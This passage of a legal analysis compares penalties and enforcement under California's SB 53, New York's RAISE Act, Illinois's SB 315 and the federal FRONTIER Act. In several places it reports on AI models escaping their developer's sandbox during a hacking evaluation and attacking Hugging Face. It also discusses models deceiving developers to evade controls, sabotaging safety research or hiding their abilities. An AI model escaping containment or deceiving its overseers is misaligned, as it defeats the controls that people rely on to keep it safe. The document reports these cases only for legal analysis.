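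SB 53's bans apply wherever the company makes the statement, including in a blog post, a press interview or a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 1047's perjury clause covered only certifications to the state, and most fraud offences require a lie meant to get money.

Suppose a company's chief scientist says on a podcast that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. She is relying on early tests and has not read a later report in which her colleagues found the opposite. She did not commit perjury, because she did not swear to the statement and believed it was true. But the company may have violated SB 53, because it already had the later report, which makes the statement hard to call reasonable. The company might argue that only the speaker's state of mind matters. The statute does not specify whose good faith counts, or to what extent an employee's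 remarks count as the company's own.

The first ban does not cover lies about smaller dangers, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers, because "catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined. The provision also does not cover silence, since saying nothing is not a statement, although a company that published a selective list of its safety incidents could be misleading people about the rest.

### Compared with perjury

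To prove perjury, a prosecutor has to show that the signer knew her statement was false. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. The company would then probably have to prove that the statement was honest and reasonable, because in California a party that relies on a defence normally has to prove it. The statute sets no standard of proof for penalties, so the ordinary civil standard should apply.

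| | SB 1047's perjury clause, June 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Certifications to the state | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following the framework |
| Mental state | Knew the statement was false | None required, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt |
| Literally true but misleading | Not perjury | Covered |
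| Proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Probably more likely than not |
| Who is punished | The person who lied | The company |
| Maximum | Four years in prison | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is therefore much easier to enforce against a company, but the company's executives have much less to fear from it. No officer has to sign a certification, so no single person is responsible for making sure that the company's statements are true.

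### The penalty clause

A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires, or produces one that does not meet the requirements;
- makes a statement that breaks either ban;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own safety framework.

The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that repeats one false claim in its framework, a transparency report and a press release has committed one violation or three.

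The penalty clause covers only large developers, but the ban on lying about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. A start-up with billions of dollars in funding but little revenue could therefore break the ban without owing any penalty under SB 53.

California's Unfair Competition Law might fill that gap. It treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and lets the attorney general or a district attorney seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and the attorney general's exclusive authority covers only the penalty "described in this section". A company would probably argue that the Legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53, and no court seems to have decided the point. This also matters for large developers because SB 53 does not itself let the attorney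 general ask a judge to order a company to follow its framework.

### From the July draft to the signed text

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), SB 53 mainly protected whistleblowers when Wiener introduced it early in 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. In their final report, published in June, they recommended that the state "trust but verify" developers' claims. Wiener added the safety frameworks, incident reports and false-statement ban to the bill in July.

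The draft of 8 July set separate penalties for ordinary violations and for "willful or reckless" ones, but left both amounts blank. It banned false statements about catastrophic risk or how it was managed, but not about compliance with the framework, and it had no exception for statements made in good faith.

A week later Wiener agreed to a detailed scale of penalties, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty depended on whether the company knew it was breaking the law and whether it had created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

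| Violation | Maximum under the July amendments | Maximum in the signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but no serious danger, or unknowing with serious danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger | $1 million, then $10 million for later violations | $1 million |
| Violation by an auditor | $10,000 | None; the law does not require audits |

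The signed law penalizes some violations more heavily than the July amendments would have, and others more lightly. Under the amendments, a company that knowingly lied about its tests without endangering anyone would have risked a $100,000 penalty, and one that repeatedly and knowingly put lives at risk would have faced up to $10 million for each later violation. The maximum in both cases is now $1 million per violation. A court can presumably still treat a deliberate lie as more severe than a careless one, but the statute does not require it to.

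Under the July version of the bill, a company that honestly made a false statement could still have owed a penalty, but a smaller one. Under the signed law, it owes nothing if it also acted reasonably, but can owe the full amount if it did not. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that accidentally skips a test required by its framework has no such defence.

Legislators also removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. The auditors would have checked whether each company had followed its framework and pointed out any passages too vague to assess. The signed law also protects fewer whistleblowers. The July text covered contractors, unpaid advisers and board members as well as ordinary employees. SB 53's own protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and other employees have to rely on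 California's general whistleblower law.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Wiener has described the result as a compromise with the governor. He told KQED (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that they had worked to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

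### What "No liability" meant

Senator Scott Wiener ended one of his social media messages announcing the July amendments with the words "No liability", according to MultiState. He meant that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not make developers liable for harm their models caused. Companies that broke the law would still face civil penalties under the same draft. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Wiener's office, the act carries civil penalties but does not impose "any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

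SB 53 leaves existing liability in place. If a model helps someone poison a water supply, the victims can still sue the developer for negligence, and SB 53 may help them. They could use the developer's published framework to show which precautions it considered necessary, then try to prove that it had not taken them. California law also sometimes presumes that a person who broke a safety law was negligent, if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A victim's lawyer would probably invoke this rule, but a court might not apply it to a law mainly about transparency.

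SB 53 closely resembles the half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal that dealt with enforcement before harm. It leaves the other half, liability after a catastrophe, to existing law.

### Enforcement before harm, and conduct the law leaves alone

Unlike SB 1047 after its August 2024 amendments, SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce nearly every duty before anyone is hurt.

The duty to report incidents is the main exception, because most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A company must also report a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, even if no one is injured, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

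KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was killed or injured and the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. This is probably right, but the second reason is open to challenge. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not asked them to escape from the test environment, so a regulator could argue that the test was not "designed to elicit" the escape. The regulator would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than just broken through its defences.

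SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a dangerous model or writing a weak framework. A company can also weaken a strong framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That deadline could complicate an investigation, because a company that skipped a test might claim it had already dropped the requirement and was about to publish the change. Investigators would want dated records of the decision.

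SB 53 also gives the state no regular way to find out whether companies are telling the truth. ARI argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is mostly right, although companies also have to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments and, when they redact a published document, keep the unredacted version for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is more optimistic. It treats the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies, but still recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

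Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law-firm publication, describes whistleblowers' remedies under SB 53 as limited to injunctions and legal fees. The act mentions only those two, but it also preserves remedies under other laws. Section 1103 of California's Labor Code makes it a misdemeanor to retaliate against an employee in breach of the state's general whistleblower law, and an individual can get up to a year in county jail. SB 53's own protections are in a separate chapter that section 1103 does not cover, but a manager who fired an engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general could violate both SB 53 and the general law, and so could face jail. If the reported breach was a lie on the company's website, the executive who told it might face no personal penalty.

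### Complaints, investigations and cases

As of December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. Little information is public, partly because incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries of these reports are due from January 2027.

In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

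OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that the model's safety report had explained this. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

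The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. If a court accepts OpenAI's reading of its framework, there was no breach. Otherwise, good faith would not excuse OpenAI for failing to follow the framework, though it might protect any statement that the company had complied. It is also unclear whether a clarification in a safety report counts as an amendment to the framework, which the company must publish with a justification. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but does not seem to have announced any action over the model. Legislators removed a requirement for auditors, who would have had to flag ambiguous passages like this one.

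The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger investigation, with Bonta announcing a formal inquiry in September while his office continued to check whether the wider industry was complying with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a blog post summarising a Politico report, lists the areas of law he mentioned: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. It also notes that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company accepted binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Those commitments could give him another way to act against OpenAI without SB 53.

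Bonta said at a conference on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well, TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reported, but he has not announced a case against the company.

The California attorney general's November suit against OpenAI mainly alleges deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community, and a court can order whoever caused it to stop.

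It is unclear whether the complaint also relies on SB 53. The allegation that OpenAI wrongly assured people about its oversight of tests could fit the false-statement provision, because a model evading its developer's control is one of the dangers the law covers. OpenAI could respond that its statements were not about a catastrophic risk, since the attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that the provision covers statements about managing a risk, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

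Even a successful SB 53 claim would not give Bonta the court-ordered changes or surrender of profits he wants, because the act's penalty clause provides for neither.

### False audits and certifications

SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so the act does not punish a dishonest outside evaluator. A developer that publishes an evaluator's report it knows to be wrong, however, may itself have made a misleading statement.

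Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who check AI systems. Their 2025 versions relied more on state control over who could do the checking than on criminal penalties. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A false or careless certificate could therefore have weakened a victim's case as well as misled the public. Legislators often rewrite a bill's penalties in its second year, so the 2026 laws may differ from these drafts.

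Existing criminal law can also apply. An auditor who knowingly files a false certificate with a state office could be prosecuted under section 115 of the Penal Code, which does not cover careless errors.

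## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, about three months before California's legislators finished SB 53. That version allowed fines ten times as large as California's for a first violation and thirty times as large for later ones. The scaled-back version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, the same as in California. None of the act's three main versions created a crime.

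### The RAISE Act as introduced

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The March text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. The attorney general could sue a company for up to 5 per cent of that total for a first violation and up to 15 per cent for later ones. The maximum penalty was therefore at least $5 million for a first violation and $15 million for a later one. SB 1047 had allowed higher percentages, but only of the cost of training one model.

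Each company would have reported its own total to the attorney general every year. Understating it would have lowered the company's maximum fine but would probably also have broken the bill's ban on false statements. That ban covered only false statements and misleading omissions that a company knowingly made about the documents the bill required.

The state did not have to show that anyone had been hurt. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction. The bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers, and it let courts hold related companies liable if the group had structured itself to avoid liability.

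The March text did not say whether private individuals other than employees could sue under it. A company that punished an employee for reporting a serious danger would have owed the employee up to $10,000, and the employee could have asked a judge for a temporary order while the case continued. New York judges sometimes infer a private right to sue that a statute does not mention, using a test from *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989), but they are reluctant to do so when the legislature has chosen someone to enforce the law.

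The bill would also have required companies to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report had to list any breaches found, and the lead auditor had to sign it to certify the results. Unlike the officers in SB 1047, the lead auditor would not have signed under penalty of perjury, and the bill set no penalty for an auditor who lied. The bill referred to the Penal Law only in its definition of "critical harm", which included large-scale harm from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

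### The version that passed in June 2025

Legislators replaced the percentages with fixed maximums. The amended text they passed in June, also published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, depending on severity.

The old and new maximums were equal for a company that had spent $200 million on training. Under the March text, a company that had spent $1 billion could have faced fines of up to $50 million and $150 million, so the change lowered the maximums for the largest developers and raised them for the smallest. It also removed the need to argue in court about training costs.

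Under the June text, the act created no private right of action, but someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law because the act did not limit other laws. Legislators also deleted the rule against shifting liability by contract. A new clause confirmed that a developer could argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The audit requirement was also removed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that it had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. The same week, the experts California's governor had asked for advice recommended third-party audits in their final report. The whistleblower section was removed as well, although section 740 of New York's Labor Law already lets workers sue an employer that punishes them for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

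Legislators removed the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before they passed it, but some later summaries get this wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly audit among the act's duties, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal of audits to the amendments agreed with the governor.

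### The governor's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. In early December she sent legislators a proposal that replaced its entire text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that her version would have capped every fine at $1 million.

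Hochul signed the June text on 19 December in return for a promise that legislators would amend it in the new year, a common arrangement in New York. The amending bill, introduced in January 2026, replaced the act entirely. The current penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and the act still excludes private lawsuits.

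| | March 2025 | June 2025 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | 5 per cent of total training compute | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | 15 per cent of total training compute | $30 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Not mentioned, except for employees | Excluded | Excluded |
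| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| False statements | Banned if knowing | Banned if knowing | Banned unless honest and reasonable |
| Crime | None | None | None |

The final version punishes the same four kinds of breach as SB 53. Its rule on false statements also matches California's, which makes the act stricter in one respect. The June text required the attorney general to prove that a company knew its statement was false. The final version also punishes careless false statements, and it covers anything the company says about catastrophic risk, not just its official documents.

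The new text also changed who can be fined. It defines large developers by SB 53's revenue threshold, whereas the June text used their spending on training. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that many AI companies attract billions in investment while earning little, and that the spending test would have covered more Chinese developers. The new text dropped a provision on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Lapowsky reported that legislators had included it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek.

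Legislators got some changes to Hochul's proposal. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, instead of California's 15 days. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk. This may give the attorney general a better case against a vague framework, since the penalty clause covers documents that do not comply with the act.

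A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write rules, including further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their main owners and contacts. If a company files false information and does not correct it, the New York State Senate's text lets the office impose a fine of $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court.

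The final act does not mention injunctions, but it leaves other laws in place. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law. This power would probably cover a company that kept ignoring its framework, but perhaps not one that skipped a single test.

It is unclear whether the larger fines ever applied. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026) dates the unamended June version's entry into force to 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed the bill. If the amendments became law only after that, the June version may have been in force for a few days.

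### The ban on unsafe releases

The biggest loss for the bill's sponsors was the removal of a one-sentence ban that had been in the text from March to December. It barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A separate clause requiring appropriate safeguards against the same risk was also removed.

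Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. The company publishes the results accurately, explains that it thinks the benefits outweigh the danger, and releases the model. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sued for up to $10 million and asked a judge to take the model off the market. Under the final text, the company may not have broken the act, because it told the truth and filed its documents.

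The company's own framework might change that. If the company promised in it not to release a model that helped amateurs make chemical weapons, releasing one would be a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. But the company decides whether to make that promise and can withdraw it later, as it could under SB 53.

Without the ban, the act mostly punishes companies for dishonesty, missing paperwork and broken promises. A legislature could easily add a prison term for lying about a dangerous model, because the lie is already illegal, but it would have to make releasing such a model unlawful before it could imprison an executive for doing so recklessly.

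The June text's ban also covered some conduct before a public release, because it defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. Under the final text, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. The state can still punish lies about the risks of internal use, and it receives regular summaries of those risks.

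Developers had reasonable objections to the ban. There is no agreed way to measure whether a risk of mass casualties is unreasonable, and a company that guessed wrong could have faced a multimillion-dollar fine without harming anyone. The ban had no exception for companies that acted in good faith. But a judge would have considered severity when setting the fine, and the attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. That would have been difficult in a borderline case but fairly easy if the company's own tests showed the danger.

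Legislators had already narrowed the ban in June. When a terrorist used a model to kill people, the March text treated the developer as contributing if it had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. The June text also required that the attack was reasonably foreseeable and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The rewrite similarly narrowed incident reporting. The June text covered a critical failure of a developer's technical controls that clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face might have met that test. The final act uses essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, which probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

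### Who asked for the cuts

The trade groups NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, and the American Innovators Network lobbied against the bill before it passed and then urged Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Lapowsky reported that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year.

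Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. It claimed that his bill would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources guessed that this had scared the governor. The American Prospect also concluded that Hochul had sided with the technology industry. However, Bores had recently raised $250,000 for her campaign at a fundraiser, so both sides had helped her. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions.

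It is less clear who asked for the smaller fines. New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul pressed for much lower amounts. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had requested, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

In her signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul described the changes as "clarifications" that would promote transparency through standardised criteria. She did not mention the fines or the ban on unsafe releases. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) said that matching California would reduce the patchwork of state rules and make expectations clearer for companies. The federal government was also pressing for uniformity. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal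 agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome.

Consistency is a good reason for states to use the same definitions and forms, because complying with two different sets costs companies money. It is a weak reason to lower a maximum fine, because a company that obeys both laws pays no fines under either. Developers could answer that they might break an unclear law by accident, and that a $10 million fine would make such a mistake more expensive. But that is an argument for clearer duties or a good-faith exception, and the new text already included a good-faith exception for false statements.

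The sponsors still presented the result as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country, and Bores said they had shown that California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling". New York's law is slightly stronger than California's, mainly because it requires faster reporting, creates a new office and sets higher fines for repeat violations.

### Illinois's SB 315

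Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Legislators largely modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It also requires the yearly audits that legislators had dropped from New York's bill and California's SB 53. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

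The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and that a company can owe at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same limits.

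According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's rules on whistleblowers and on filing disclosures with the state apply from 1 January 2027. Large developers don't need a safety framework or an audit until 1 January 2028. So if a company ignores its published framework in 2027, New York can fine it, but Illinois probably cannot.

Audits were the most disputed part of the Illinois bill. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected to them. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets. The amendments responded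 to concerns from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and excluded private lawsuits.

Capitol News Illinois also reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Neither the June text nor the final text contains that requirement.

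### False statements and missed audits in the two states

New York's RAISE Act requires each framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A company that skips an outside review therefore breaks the law only if it promised one. In Illinois, a large developer that hires no auditor in 2028 will break the law whatever its framework says. That violation is easy to prove, because the company either hired an auditor or did not.

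A dishonest company might still prefer to skip the audit. If it had failed to run several tests that its framework promised, an auditor would probably discover and record this, giving the attorney general evidence of several violations. Skipping the audit is one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million the first time, which is no higher than the fine for a violation the audit might find. The company would be taking a risk, though, because a missing audit invites an investigation and later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each.

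Illinois's audits should also make false statements easier to detect than they are in New York, because whoever reads the auditor's report can compare it with what the company said publicly. But an audit of compliance doesn't show whether the framework was good, so a company with a weak one could pass every year.

An audit can also help a company defend a false statement. New York exempts statements that were honest and reasonable, and relying on an independent auditor's report would be good evidence of both. If Illinois's courts accept a similar defence, then after a careless audit it could be that neither party can be punished, because the company reasonably believed the auditor and the auditor did not know the report was wrong.

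SB 315's civil penalties may not apply to auditors, whether they are careless or dishonest. SB 1047's final text would have fined auditors for knowing misrepresentations. To punish an auditor who lies, Illinois might have to rely on general criminal law. Perjury would apply only if the law required the auditor to give her report under oath. Illinois's forgery offence can cover a document with materially false contents if the person who made it intended to defraud someone, so it might apply to an auditor who invented test results to collect her fee.

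Federal wire fraud could also apply if the developer had paid for a genuine audit and received a fake one, because the developer would have lost money through a lie. The charge would be much harder to use if the developer had wanted a fake audit, because the people deceived would be the state and the public, and neither had paid for the report. Prosecutors would need to find a different victim, such as someone who had invested in the company because of the clean audit.

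### Other state bills

Other state bills have proposed similar duties. The Free State Foundation (2026), a technology policy think tank, listed a New Jersey bill that would require companies to run AI safety tests and report the results to the state. It also listed another Illinois bill, SB 3312, which would require developers to report safety incidents and publish their risk management plans.

In June 2025, Michigan Representative Sarah Lightner introduced two AI bills. HB 4668 would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire auditors, with civil fines for violations. HB 4667 would make it a felony to develop, possess or use an AI system with the intent to commit a crime. A fraudster who built a tool for stealing passwords could go to prison under HB 4667, but the bill probably would not cover an executive who carelessly released a dangerous model without testing it, because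 it requires intent to commit a crime.

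## The FRONTIER Act and penalties for defying an order to halt a model

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop using a dangerous model, and people who wilfully defied an order could go to prison. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act gives an official the power to issue such an order.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues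 counts as a new one. Only breaking an emergency order can lead to prison under the bill.

### When Commerce could halt a model

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House text defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as in SB 53, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, but the federal list of weapons also includes cyber weapons.

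The bill's definition of an imminent risk is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because the risk must be present or impending but the harm need not be. For example, a model might be able to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent when nobody is known to be trying. The bill does not settle whether that risk is imminent. The Secretary could argue that it exists today, and the company could answer that this reading would make almost every catastrophic risk imminent, so the word would add nothing.

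The power covers every frontier developer, including those with little revenue. An order can be narrow, such as one that cuts off certain users or requires a particular safeguard. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company could not escape it by training a close copy.

### How a developer could contest an order

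Every order would start as a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary view of the evidence. The Secretary would first have to warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last for up to 45 days.

The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. Federal agencies already use this standard to suspend contractors suspected of misconduct. In that setting it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than the ordinary civil standard requires. The Secretary could also choose the official who ran the hearing.

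After that, the Secretary could issue a final order with a written explanation. A final order would last up to 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time. The company could apply at any point to have an order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

The company could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the danger differently. Suing would not suspend the order.

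No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to decide whether the act itself was constitutional. A company might therefore spend 45 days under an order that no judge had examined, and no judge would ever examine it if the Secretary then let it lapse.

### Penalties for breaking an order

Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The attorney general could also ask a judge for an injunction without having to prove that the violation would cause irreparable harm.

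The criminal clause applies to a person who wilfully violates an order or wilfully gets someone else to violate it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them. Executives could be prosecuted, and so could an engineer who knowingly went along with a violation or a manager at a cloud company who kept the model running for the developer. The clause would not cover a stranger who had already downloaded a published model and ran it at home, because he would not be acting with the developer.

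The Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that acting "wilfully" generally means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. Prosecutors could easily prove that knowledge against an executive who had read the order. An engineer who honestly thought the order allowed some internal testing would have a defence, but an executive who understood the order and thought it was invalid probably would not. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Court accepted a sincere misunderstanding of the law as a defence, but not a sincere belief that the law was unconstitutional.

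The criminal fine is small for a company, since the civil penalty for a single day could be ten times as high. General federal sentencing law sometimes lets a judge impose a fine of twice the profit from a crime, which could be much larger. But the clause mainly affects individuals.

Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had defied the order, but probably not that the model was dangerous. The bill bars courts from re-examining a final order in an enforcement action, but does not make clear whether a criminal trial counts as one. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had broken wartime price controls. The sellers could not challenge the controls at their trial, but they could have done so earlier in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which concerned deportation orders,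 the Court held that the government generally cannot base a conviction on an administrative order that the defendant had no meaningful chance to challenge in court.

A conviction for defying a final order would probably survive an appeal, because the company could have challenged the order in Washington. A conviction for defying a provisional order that later lapsed would be much more likely to be overturned. Congress could fix this by letting companies challenge provisional orders in court immediately, while still requiring them to obey in the meantime.

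The criminal clause does not cover the licensed evaluators who would assess the largest developers. The bill bans them from knowingly misrepresenting a danger but sets no fine for it. A dishonest evaluator could lose its licence, and a person who lied in a report to Commerce could be prosecuted under the existing federal false-statement offence.

### Existing crimes of disobedience

Ignoring an official order is already a crime in several settings. Under federal mining law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected part of a mine, and an operator who knowingly refuses faces up to a year in prison for a first conviction. Contempt of a federal court has no fixed maximum sentence, but a defendant can demand a jury if the sentence could exceed six months.

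| Order | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Wilful | 10 years |
| Federal export controls | Wilful | 20 years |
| Order to leave a mine because of imminent danger | Knowing | 1 year for a first conviction |
| Order of a federal court | Wilful | No fixed maximum |

The government has already used export controls to halt AI models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic had to cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June. An executive who wilfully broke those restrictions could have faced twice the sentence set out in the FRONTIER Act. Export control decisions are also largely exempt from ordinary court review.

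The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In that respect, it would be less strict for developers than the law that applied to Anthropic in June. But an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign government.

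### Anthropic's draft bill

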